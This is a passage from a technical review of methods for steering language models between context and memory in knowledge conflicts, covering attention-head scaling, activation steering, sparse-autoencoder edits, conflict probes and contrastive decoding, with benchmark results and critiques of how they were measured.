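2. Scale each head up and down on these prompts, and record how the probability of the wanted answer changes. Discard heads that make it less likely in any version, then keep the highest scorers: five in smaller models and ten in larger ones. Heads that help when amplified form one set, and heads that help when reduced or reversed form another.
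3. Run the model on a new prompt without changing anything, and save the selected heads' outputs.
4. Run it again on the same prompt, adding a multiple β of the saved output to each selected head's new output. β is positive for the first set and negative for the second, and the researchers tune both values on validation data.

The second run is what separates JuICE from ordinary scaling. If h₁ is a head's output in the first run and h₂ its output in the second, then

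one run: h + βh = (1 + β)h

two runs: h₂ + βh₁

The toy transformer shows why this helps. Suppose copying dominates, so both of its heads look like context heads, and we want the memory answer. If we delete only the first head, the second can no longer locate the token that followed the earlier query, so it attends to the subject instead and writes the true answer. Deleting both heads in one run removes that answer. With β = −1, JuICE cancels the first head's output in the second run, so the second head recalls the fact. JuICE then subtracts what the second head wrote in the first run, when it was still copying. This lowers the copied answer and keeps the recalled one.

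### Accuracy in both directions

The table gives average accuracy on six kinds of fact when the aim was to restore the memory answer. "Instruction" means telling the model to ignore the context, and "one run" means JuICE without the second run. PH3 used 200 examples to choose its heads.

| Model | Prompt | Unmodified | Instruction | PH3 | One run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Clean | 78.1% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 76.7% | 79.1% |
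| Gemma-2b | Substitution | 11.3% | 29.6% | 41.1% | 59.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemma-2b | Coherent | 0.2% | 10.5% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3-8B | Clean | 78.7% | 78.7% | 80.7% | 80.2% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3-8B | Substitution | 11.0% | 70.1% | 78.1% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3-8B | Coherent | 0.4% | 3.7% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |

In five of the six models tested, JuICE's lead over PH3 was larger in coherent conflicts than in substitution conflicts, as expected if heads chosen on single sentences change role in passages. The exception was Gemma-2b, where JuICE led by 31 points in coherent conflicts and 34 in substitution conflicts. In Olmo-7B, PH3 scored slightly higher than JuICE on substitution conflicts (78.4% against 77.5%). In Phi-2, JuICE restored only about half of the answers in either kind of conflict.

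JuICE also transferred better across topics than earlier head interventions, which had been weak at this. Li and colleagues selected heads using only data on capitals, but in Gemma-2b JuICE raised accuracy on company headquarters from 0.7% to 60.0% in substitution conflicts, compared with 22.4% for PH3. On book authors, PH3 cut the model's accuracy on clean prompts from 73.0% to 33.3%, while JuICE raised it to 79.8%. The gains also mostly held when the prompts were reworded.

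To promote the context answer, the researchers selected heads using a task of completing a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than" with "early". They tested the method on this task, three similar tasks, and questions with substituted answers from Longpre and colleagues' dataset. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma-2b and from 43.4% to 66.8% in Llama 3-8B. In the same two models, PH3 reached 60.0% and 55.6%, and instructions to follow the context reached 47.4% and 46.9%.

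Nearly half of JuICE's gain in these two models came from the proverb task the researchers had used to choose the heads. On the dataset with substituted answers, Llama 3-8B improved only from 18.5% to 35.3%, and in three of the six models, a method that contrasts predictions with and without the context did better than JuICE. The proverb tasks also don't measure judgement about sources, because the user has explicitly asked for the odd ending.

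When set to favor memory, Llama 3-8B was about 84% to 85% accurate with no context, with a false sentence and with a false passage. The context had almost no effect on how often the model was right, which is close to clamping. Leaving the passage out would probably work about as well and take only one run. None of the tests that promoted memory included a true passage, such as one correcting an outdated fact. A model set to ignore a persuasive falsehood would probably ignore the correction too.

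Li and colleagues hold that neither context nor memory is always the correct source to follow, and they leave the choice to the user and the application. They do not present JuICE as a way to determine which source is true. The user chooses before the model reads the document, and JuICE then applies that choice to every document, reliable or not.

### Weighing evidence or responding to form

If a head supports memory against a bare assertion but context against a detailed passage, the model may be responding to the strength of the evidence. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the passages in Li and colleagues' dataset offer no real evidence. For example, the passage that names Beijing as France's capital praises the city's culture and landmarks and calls it a centre for politics, but cites no source, date or event to support the claim.

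The passage is also longer and more fluent than the single sentence, names Beijing three times instead of once, and ends with "Question:" and "Answer:", where the substitution prompt repeats its sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that repetition and the wording of a question can each greatly change whether a model answers from context or memory. Any of these differences could have reversed the role of head 9.3. A fairer experiment would hold length, repetition and the final question fixed, vary whether the passage gives reasons that bear on the claim, and include true passages as well as false ones.

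Length alone is probably not the main cause, judging by a related task. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well five small models retrieve a stated fact from a context of up to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other statement shared the queried key, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. At greater lengths, competing statements caused large losses in positions where neutral text did little harm. This task tested competition within the context, not between context and memory. Irrelevant text can matter when memory is involved, as Fouilhé and colleagues found with their plant-biology filler.

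Besides length and repetition, models can respond to how authoritatively a prompt presents a claim. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and changed only its presentation. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of cases when the prompt gave it high authority, as in "The grass is definitely purple", and in 14% when the prompt gave it low authority, for example by calling it "an unverified rumor". Some of the model's internal activation values tracked this authority, and exchanging them between paired prompts reproduced 68% of the difference, so the model used that information to choose between the prompt and its memory.

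Discounting a rumour is reasonable, since claims that people label as unverified are probably wrong more often. Trusting the word "definitely" is harder to defend, because anyone can add it to a false sentence. Shih and colleagues show that stated authority changes how much the model relies on the context. They don't show that it helps the model tell right contexts from wrong ones, because all the conflicting claims in their experiment were false.

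## Directions in activation space that set which source is used

An attention head can favour memory on one topic and context on another, and a fluent false passage can reverse its role. But every head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers have also searched there for a direction (a vector) that controls which source a model uses. An activation's position along that direction is a single number, and changing it would be simpler than choosing a set of heads. It might also work across topics and kinds of prompt.

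### A direction learned from instructions

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) adds an instruction to each prompt, such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", to make clear which answer the user wants. If the context states that the capital of France is London, the correct answer is "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. The paper scores models by pair accuracy, the share of examples that a model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always follows the context or always uses its memory scores 0%.

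Pair accuracy measures how well a model follows an instruction about which source to use. Both halves of a pair contain the same false context, so a model could score 100% without being any better at telling true statements from false ones.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, using false paragraphs about 23 kinds of fact, and then looked for the layers where the instruction takes effect. They ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction and patched attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. A 32-layer model has about 4 billion possible sets of layers, so they used a search whose compute grows linearly with the number of layers. It first finds an unbroken range of layers where patching brings the other prompt's answer into the residual stream, then adds any later layers that would otherwise suppress that answer before it reached the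 output.

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from the context one to the memory one, or the reverse. The probability of the context answer stayed low until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to encode which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it.

Minder and colleagues then tried to find this record in layer 16 as a single direction, a vector u of length 1. The matrix P = uuᵀ extracts the part of an activation h that lies along u:

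Ph = (u · h) u

The rest of the activation is (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix. During training, they replaced the part along u with the corresponding part from the prompt with the opposite instruction:

h′ = (I − P) h(this prompt) + P h(other prompt)

They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u until this swap made the model give the other prompt's answer. Because the two prompts differed only in the instruction, u had to carry the instruction's effect.

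With u in hand, they no longer needed a second prompt. They deleted the instruction and set the component to a constant c:

h′ = (I − P) h + c u

With c = 6 for the context answer and c = −6 for the memory answer, both chosen on validation data, pair accuracy in the fine-tuned model was 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. In the original instruct model, which had never trained on the task, the same u reached 73% without any examples in the prompt, well above the written instruction. In the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, it scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples it did better than the written instruction.

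Minder and colleagues suggest that such a direction may be fundamental to how language models choose a source. The transfer to the untuned instruct model is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the direction. They also found one in Gemma-2 9B and another in Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama-3.1-8B, pair accuracy correlated at 0.908 with the gap between the values that the two instructions produced along u.

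That correlation shows that models which obey the instruction well also separate the two instructions along u. It does not show that a model sets this value by assessing a document, because the experiment never varied whether the context was true. Minder and colleagues leave getting the model to decide for itself when to use the context to future work. They also note that the method works better when the model can copy its answer directly. For example, if the context redefines 5 as 9, (5 + 1)/2 should come out as 5 instead of 3, and models had more trouble producing such answers than ones stated in the context.

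### Replacing a component or adding to it

Other methods add a fixed vector to the activation and leave its existing component in place. If we expand the replacement formula, we can compare the two directly:

replacing: h′ = h + (c − u · h) u

adding: h′ = h + αu

Suppose that, without any intervention, an official record gives an activation a value of 2 along u and a joke gives it −1. Adding 3u shifts these values to 5 and 2, which preserves the gap between them. Replacing the component along u with 6u clamps both values to 6, which erases whatever the model had computed along u about the difference between the record and the joke.

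Clamping the coordinate does not necessarily clamp r, the model's reliance on context, because the rest of the activation is unchanged and later layers can still respond to other signs that the page is a joke. Conversely, a large enough addition can clamp r by pushing every prompt far toward the same source. Only a two-sided test can therefore show how much of the model's judgement remains, whether the intervention clamps the coordinate or adds to it.

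### Why copying may be easier to induce than recall

Farahani and colleagues derived a vector from the contrast between relevant and irrelevant sentences. For facts covering 27 kinds of relation, they had a language model write two sentences that name the same false answer. Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, so the relevant sentence places the ridge in the Americas, while the irrelevant one describes the Americas as a popular source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the difference between the average activations at the false answer:

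v = mean(irrelevant) − mean(relevant)

The intervention adds the vector v, scaled by α, to the activations of the tokens that name the false answer. A positive α shifts these activations from the pattern of a relevant claim toward that of an irrelevant mention, which should make the model recall the true answer, and a negative α should make it copy the false one. Moderate scales worked best (+30 for recall and −3 for copying), while ±100 made the output nonsense.

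The table gives the share of answers that matched the target, taken from whichever layer had the highest share. The question came before the context. PopQA and EntityQuestions are sets of factual questions.

| Model | Recall, PopQA | Recall, EntityQuestions | Copying, PopQA | Copying, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
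| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

The paper's text gives different figures for a few of these peaks, such as 54% instead of 46% for copying in T5Gemma. Recall peaked higher than copying in both sets of figures. The gap was wider when the context came first, where recall peaked at 43% to 70% and copying at 3% to 31%. These scores do not support the conclusion in the paper's subtitle that copying is easier to induce than recall.

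The evidence for that conclusion is that inducing recall required a change to the activations ten times as large as inducing copying did. Inducing recall also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is. It worked only at the tokens naming the false answer, whereas copying could also be induced at the subject's name or the last token. Restoring recall in Gemma reduced attention to the false answer in later layers and increased attention to the subject, and the true answer then overtook the false one.

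Two features of the experiment make the comparison uneven. The prompts told the models to copy the shortest exact answer from the context if one was present, so restoring recall meant overriding an instruction. The two tests also started from different contexts. The recall test used a context that clearly asserted a false answer, while the copying test used a vague sentence such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry". That sentence makes no claim about the subject of the question, so a model that responds with "Dublin" has not come to trust a claim.

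Farahani and colleagues suggest that intervening at the last token is too late to restore recall, because the model is already using the context by then. Yet Minder and colleagues restored it in a larger model by intervening only at the last token. The failure may therefore be specific to this vector or to small models. Intervening at the false answer would also be harder in practice, because someone must first find that answer in the document.

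### Editing sparse features

A direction in the residual stream can mix several concepts, so adding it may have unwanted effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites an activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + b

Here each f is a direction called a feature, each z is that feature's strength, and b is a constant vector. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one activation, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept.

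Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used these features in a method called SpARE, described in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They gave a model passages that contradicted its memory and grouped the prompts by whether the answer followed the passage or the memory. For each feature, they calculated the mutual information between its strength and the source followed, which measures how much knowing the strength reduces uncertainty about the source. They kept the highest-scoring features and labelled each a context feature or a memory feature, depending on the group in which its average strength was higher.

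To promote the memory answer to a new prompt, SpARE edits the last token's activation in several layers. Where z is a feature's present strength,

amount removed from a context feature = min(z, its average when the model followed the context)

amount added to a memory feature = max(its average when the model followed memory − z, 0)

SpARE converts these amounts back into directions, multiplies them by a chosen strength α and applies them to the activation. With α = 1, a context feature at or below its usual level falls to zero, and a memory feature below its usual level rises to that level. SpARE therefore partly clamps these features, so prompts whose feature strengths differ below the usual levels end up with the same strengths.

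SpARE changes an activation most when it is furthest from the pattern the operator wants, so the size of the edit depends on the prompt. However, the method does not account for whether the passage is correct. If the operator has chosen memory, SpARE removes more of the context features when they are strongly active, even if the model has good reason to accept a correction in the passage.

Control still depends on how the features are edited. When Zhao and colleagues applied a fixed edit regardless of how active the features already were, the answers hardly changed. When they only removed features, the model gave neither the context answer nor the memory answer, and only adding features did worse than no intervention.

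A feature that correlates strongly with the choice may have little effect on it. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) amplified context features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B. Some single features, including one with a fairly low mutual information score, changed more answers than SpARE's whole set. The researchers then selected features that many other features activate, which left only eight to edit in this model. Across models, this method's accuracy was on average 18% higher than that of the best earlier method that edits many features.

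The main test used only passages with substituted answers that the model had originally rejected, and it counted a switch to the substituted answer as a success. Accuracy therefore rose only when the model repeated a false statement it had previously resisted. A separate check for side effects used prompts without conflicts, so it could not detect this loss of resistance either.

### The asymmetry can reverse

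SpARE was also better at promoting context answers than memory answers, but a newer method mostly shows the opposite pattern. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, selected questions that a model answered correctly in five phrasings but got wrong when given a false passage. Their vector is the average last-token activation for the question alone, minus the average for the passage followed by the question. They add it in the layer where the directions of the two averages differ most.

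The table compares the two methods on Longpre and colleagues' dataset of substituted answers. Lou and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, while SpARE's tests used base models with three examples in the prompt.

| Method and model | Memory answers, before and after | Context answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SpARE, Llama 3-8B | 26.6% → 47.5% | 42.7% → 77.7% |
| SpARE, Gemma-2-9B | 26.3% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 73.8% |
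| Single vector, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Single vector, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |

In three of the four models that Lou and colleagues tested, all except Qwen3-8B, the gain was larger toward memory than toward context. Instruction tuning, the examples or the way answers were scored could explain the difference between the studies. Whether copying is easier to induce than recall depends on the model and on how the researchers found the vector.

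Lou and colleagues also reran earlier methods in their own experimental setup. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SpARE reached 58.7% for memory answers and 52.7% for context answers, while the direction from Minder and colleagues reached 53.5% and 52.3%, respectively. SpARE thus lost much of its original advantage in promoting context answers in this setup.

### Detecting a conflict

Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations to tell whether a passage agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it. A system could use such probes to intervene only when the two conflict. The probes worked best on activations from the middle layers, where SpARE also had the most effect. They may have partly detected awkward edits, because the contradictory passages contained substituted answers.

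Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, extended this work to code. They told Llama 3 models, for example, that Python no longer included a function the models had just used. The 8-billion-parameter model kept using the function about 83% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to tell which source an answer relied on. The probes were nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same kind of task.

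The paper's headline accuracy of 80.65% comes from a harder test, in which probes trained on factual questions classified code prompts. Layer 20 of the largest model achieved this score, the best of that model's 32 layers. Most layers scored close to 50%, which is chance. In one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 28%. A score that far below chance means that the probe's direction separates the code prompts but with the labels reversed, so steering along it could push the answers the wrong way.

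Bae and colleagues also built steering vectors from their probes. In the largest model, a vector based on factual questions changed which source the model used in 12.6% of attempts on code. On questions about capitals, steering the same model toward memory succeeded in 20% of attempts, and steering it toward context succeeded in 1%. The probes accurately detected which source a model used, but steering with the vectors did not control that choice strongly.

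As with AdaCAD's measure of disagreement, even a perfect conflict detector would not reveal which source is right. In the odds formula for trusting a context, the weight of this evidence is

P(alarm | context right) / P(alarm | memory right)

If the alarm responds only to disagreement, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. It would go off both when a page correctly reports that Spain has replaced Argentina as world champion and when a page recommends putting glue on pizza. The alarm could still prompt a second search or an answer that reports both claims, but deciding between the claims requires other evidence.

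Steering can also affect how well a probe detects a conflict between context and memory. When Zhao and colleagues used SpARE to promote memory answers, their probe immediately became worse at detecting the conflict, and it became better when they promoted context answers. A system that is steered to answer from memory but warns the user about a contradictory document should therefore probably run the probe before it edits the activation.

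### Instruction, relevance or credibility

What a direction encodes depends partly on the contrast used to find it. Minder and colleagues contrasted two instructions, Farahani and colleagues contrasted relevant with irrelevant sentences, and Zhao and colleagues contrasted prompts on which the model had made different choices. None contrasted true contexts with false ones, so there is no particular reason to expect any of these directions to represent credibility.

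Lou and colleagues tested whether their vector represents conflict or merely the presence of text before the question. They made two more vectors in the same way, one from passages that agreed with the correct answer and one from irrelevant passages. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were 0.875 to 0.899, where 1 means the same direction. On Li and colleagues' dataset of substitution and coherent conflicts, the original vector increased the share of memory-based answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. The vector from agreeing passages increased it to 72.6%, and the vector from irrelevant passages to 74.0%.

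A vector made without conflicts thus produced about four fifths of the shift toward memory. Adding any of the three vectors makes the activation more like that for a question with no text before it, which may be why the model answers from memory. Using conflicts to make the vector mattered more for the shift toward context. The original vector raised the share of context answers from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the other two raised it by less than 3 percentage points.

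The vector also changes more than the choice of source. Even with no conflicting context, pushing the model toward memory made it miss up to 19% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the dataset.

When Lou and colleagues applied the vector toward context in other tasks, it slightly improved how well models followed instructions about format and length, and it helped them find facts in long conversations. These results are consistent with the vector making the model use whatever is in the prompt. On a benchmark with deliberately false documents, which gives models credit for following them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 62% to 82%. On a benchmark with ordinary retrieved pages, which can be outdated or irrelevant, its score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

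A single line from memory to context may also be too simple. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) examined conflicts among three sources: a model's original weights, a small trained addition to those weights, and the context. It built one vector for the addition and another for the context, and each raised the probability of its own source's answer. With three sources, moving away from the context does not by itself determine which of the other two the model will use.

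Researchers could separate these interpretations by measuring u · h before using the direction to steer. They would need right and wrong passages of similar length and style, including some that correct an error in the model's memory. They would take the measurements while changing one feature at a time, such as the instruction, whether the passage concerns the subject, or whether it comes from an official record or a page marked as satire.

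If the component along u changes only with the instruction, u is a switch that the user sets. If the component is also lower for irrelevant passages but the same for the record and the satire, u encodes relevance as well. If it is higher for the record when there is no instruction, u may encode credibility. Swapping only this component between the record and satire prompts would test whether the model uses this information. If the answers change, replacing the component with a constant would discard a sign of credibility that the model uses, whereas adding a vector might preserve it.

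The activations that Shih and colleagues linked to a claim's stated authority would be a natural place to start.

### When steering goes the wrong way

An intervention can work on average and still fail on many individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested added vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. In Llama 2-7B Chat, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets.

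Two measurements predicted how well steering would work. One was how closely the activation differences for individual examples aligned with their average. The other was how well examples with and without the desired behaviour separated along that average direction, which Braun and colleagues measured with d′, a discrimination statistic from signal detection theory. In a follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun argues that adding one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that a model does not represent along a straight line. Shu's experiment with colours suggests another cause of unreliable steering, since later layers can respond to the same vector in opposite ways on different prompts.

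Failures of this kind would do more than weaken a method for controlling reliance on context. Suppose the method changes r by an amount that varies between prompts but is unrelated to whether the context is right or to the original value of r. The average gap between right and wrong contexts stays the same, but the values of r become more spread out, so

discrimination after = discrimination before × σ / √(σ² + τ²)

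where σ is the original spread of r among right contexts (and among wrong ones), and τ is the spread of the changes, both in standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve and a third of them go the wrong way, τ is about 2.3 times the average change. Raising r by an average of half of σ would then reduce a discrimination of 1 to about 0.65. An inconsistent push toward the context can therefore make the model worse at judging contexts, while a perfectly even one would leave its discrimination unchanged. The wrong-way rate for personality questions may not hold for knowledge conflicts, but researchers could measure it there by reporting the change for each prompt as well as the average.

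How reliably steering works can also depend on the model and the test prompts. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three models to acknowledge hints in the prompt when explaining their answers. This worked reliably only in the largest, Gemma-3 12B. In that model, the size of the effect depended mainly on the test prompts and much less on the data used to derive the vector. So a vector that works well on one set of conflicts may have a much smaller effect on another.

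*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that there is no settled explanation of why adding vectors works. Written instructions are often more effective. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders steer models much better than earlier tests had suggested, but still not quite as well as prompts on a general steering benchmark. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the written instruction also worked better than the direction that Minder and colleagues had extracted from it. Their method of replacing a component avoids one source of inconsistency, because every prompt ends up with the same value along u. But later layers could still respond to that value differently depending on the prompt, and Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their findings extend to methods that use projections.

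## Decoding that contrasts answers with and without the context

To choose each token, contrastive decoding runs the model on the prompt with and without the context and compares the two predictions. Its basic form needs no training and uses only the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, whereas scaling attention heads and adding steering vectors both require access to the model's activations.

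### Context-aware decoding

Most later methods build on context-aware decoding (CAD), which *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced to make models pay more attention to their context. In the paper's opening example, LLaMA was given a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won it twice.

Let P₁ be a token's probability with the context and P₀ its probability without it. The ratio P₁/P₀ measures how much the context raised the token. CAD multiplies the ordinary probability by a power of this ratio:

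weight = P₁ × (P₁ / P₀)^α

The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Logits differ from log probabilities only by a constant that all tokens share, and the softmax cancels that constant, so

new probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) × logits with context − α × logits without context]

Suppose that after the false sentence about Poland, a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.55 and "London" 0.45. Without the sentence, it gives them 0.90 and 0.01. At α = 1, the new weights are

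Warsaw: 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34

London: 0.45² / 0.01 = 20.25

London's share of the total is about 98%. With the false sentence in the context, "Warsaw" was still slightly more probable than "London", and CAD reversed the order. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. If Poland had moved its capital to London after the model's training, the same four probabilities would give the same answer, which would then be correct.

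The effect on reliance, the log odds r of the context answer against the memory answer, is easy to state. If r₀ is its value without the context and r₁ its value with it, then

r after CAD = r₀ + (1 + α)(r₁ − r₀)

In the example, r₀ is −4.5 and r₁ is −0.2, so CAD raises r to 4.1. The difference r₁ − r₀ measures how far the context moved the model, and CAD multiplies this difference by 1 + α. At α = 1, the model answers as if it had read two independent sentences, each with the same effect as the actual one. CAD can widen the gap between right and wrong contexts if the right ones already move the model further. But it adds no information about which contexts are right, and it gives relatively less weight to how strongly the model favors its own answer without the context.

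Shi and colleagues tested CAD on news summaries, with α = 0.5, and on questions with a supporting passage, with α = 1 for conflicts. On NQ-Swap, the questions with substituted answers that Longpre and colleagues built, LLaMA-30B gave the substituted answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. CAD also raised this untuned model's accuracy on questions with unaltered passages from 23.8% to 34.0%. On a set of news articles, it raised the summaries' score on an automatic check of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. In the OPT family, the gain on conflicts grew with model size.

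The results were less favourable for FLAN-T5, whose instruction tuning had included the same kind of questions. For the 11-billion-parameter version, CAD raised accuracy on passages with substituted answers from 73.0% to 77.1%, but lowered it on unaltered passages from 85.5% to 82.5%.

### Damage when context and memory agree

CAD favors tokens that the context made more likely, which often does little for a correct answer the model already knew. Suppose a true sentence in the context raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.90 to 0.95 and that of a stray token from 0.0001 to 0.02. At α = 1, "Warsaw" gets a weight of 0.95² / 0.90, or about 1, and the stray token gets 0.02² / 0.0001, or 4. The stray token becomes about four times as likely as "Warsaw", even though the context and the model's memory both supported "Warsaw".

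In an example from *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B was given a passage listing the years in which the United States won Olympic gold in ice hockey. The model correctly answered "1960" under ordinary sampling, but with CAD it replied that the passage did not provide the answer.

The contrast also affects the token that ends an answer. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that at α = 1, Llama3-8B named the right country and then kept copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, shortening "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral-7B sometimes printed rows of underscores. Exact-match scoring marks all of these wrong, so a fall in accuracy under CAD does not show that the model went back to its memory.

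Later methods have three different aims. Many are meant to prevent this damage when the context and the model's memory don't conflict. Others are meant to make the model follow the context more fully when the two do conflict. Only a few are meant to judge which source is right. A method that achieves the first two aims can still leave the model repeating every false claim in the context.

### Setting the strength token by token

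*AdaCAD* (2024) replaces the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, recalculated at every token. This divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of the two, ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no tokens in common. In the Poland example it is about 0.27, which gives "London" a probability of 72% instead of 98%. After a true sentence about Warsaw, the two predictions are nearly identical, so AdaCAD changes almost nothing. It therefore does less damage when the context and memory agree, but it does not determine which source is right when they conflict.

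*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) presents COIECD, which also aims to follow the context in a conflict and otherwise leave the prediction alone. It uses entropy-based lower and upper bounds to identify candidate tokens that suggest a conflict, then scores those tokens by a different rule from the rest. In the paper's tests on LLaMA2-13B, the lower bound did more than the upper bound to help the model follow conflicting contexts.

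Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, add measures of confidence. They combine the divergence between the predictions with the amount by which the context lowers the entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens when the model has the context. These signals set a weight λ between 0 and 1:

weight of token = P₁^λ × P₀^(1−λ)

On Llama3-70B, average accuracy across six question sets rose from 66.5% with ordinary decoding to 77.9%, compared with 68.7% for AdaCAD. On NQ-Swap, the share of substituted answers rose from 55.7% to 88.3%.

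The formulas in the paper do not explain this last gain. With λ between 0 and 1, r stays between r₀ and r₁, so the method cannot favour the context answer over the memory answer more than ordinary decoding does. The printed formula for λ also gives the context less weight as the conflict grows, although the text describes the opposite. Jiang and colleagues list CoCoA with a constant added to λ, which takes λ past 1. In their rerun, CoCoA usually did worse than ordinary decoding. On TriviaQA, for example, Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 85.7% to 90.4%, but in the rerun it lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 39.0%. Ordinary decoding also scored much lower in the rerun, so the two tests must have differed in other ways, such as the prompts or the scoring.

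### A dial between memory and context

CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, describe, can push in either direction. It first checks whether the context raised the entropy of the prediction. If it did, CK-PLUG treats the token as a possible conflict and scores the leading candidates by

score = α × log P₀ + (1 − α) × log (P₁ / P₀)

The score depends only on the model's memory at α = 1, and only on the change caused by the context at α = 0. At α = 0.5, the two P₀ terms cancel and leave half of log P₁, so the candidates rank as they would in ordinary decoding.

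Bi and colleagues measured CK-PLUG's control with Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio, which rises as a model relies more on memory. On questions with substituted answers, Llama3-8B's ratio was 43.5% without CK-PLUG, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. Checking for conflict before applying the formula also kept the text usable. At α = 0, 82.4% of answers matched either the context or the model's memory, close to the unmodified model's 83.7%, but only 53.8% did when the researchers applied the formula to every token.

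The entropy check can miss a persuasive false passage. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90 without the context, and a fluent passage leads it to give "London" 0.97, the entropy falls and CK-PLUG does not intervene. This would matter most to an operator who has set CK-PLUG to favor memory as a guard against false pages.

CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which replaces the operator's setting with

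α = entropy with context / (entropy with context + entropy without context)

This mode gives memory more weight when the context leaves the model less certain, using the model's confidence as evidence of which source is right. Across four models and six tasks that used retrieved Wikipedia pages, scores rose in 20 of the 24 combinations, by at most 6.4 points. Bi and colleagues did not score the mode separately on right and wrong pages, so the gains could come from better judgement between the sources or from less damage to answers where the sources agreed.

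### Deciding when to intervene

Other methods decide once per question whether to use a contrast. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict conflicts from attention. Its input is the share of each head's attention that goes to the model's own output rather than the passage. If the classifier predicts a conflict, their method, DCRD, contrasts the predictions with and without the passage. Otherwise it uses ordinary decoding.

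Zhou and colleagues tested DCRD on ConflictKG, a set of 4,466 items they built from Wikidata. For the conflicting items, they changed the fact that answers the question and had a language model write a passage around the new version. The table gives accuracy for Llama3-8B. The expected answer is always the one in the passage.

| Decoding | Passage conflicts | Passage does not conflict |
|---|---|---|
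| Ordinary | 58.3% | 77.5% |
| CAD | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| AdaCAD | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| COIECD | 67.2% | 77.6% |
| DCRD | 73.8% | 85.0% |

DCRD did better in both columns, but the gain on items without a conflict is surprising, because accuracy would have stayed at 77.5% if the classifier had sent all of them to ordinary decoding. It must have sent some to the contrast, which improved the answers. The classifier may therefore detect something broader than conflict, such as signs that the model will underuse the passage. It also depends somewhat on its training data. With Llama2-7B, DCRD's accuracy on ConflictKG was 81.1% when the classifier was trained on similar items and 76.9% when it was trained on NQ-Swap.

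In the conflicting items, an answer counts as correct if it repeats the researchers' altered version of the fact. DCRD therefore prevents damage and follows the context more fully, but it is not meant to reject a false passage.

### Checking the answer against the passage

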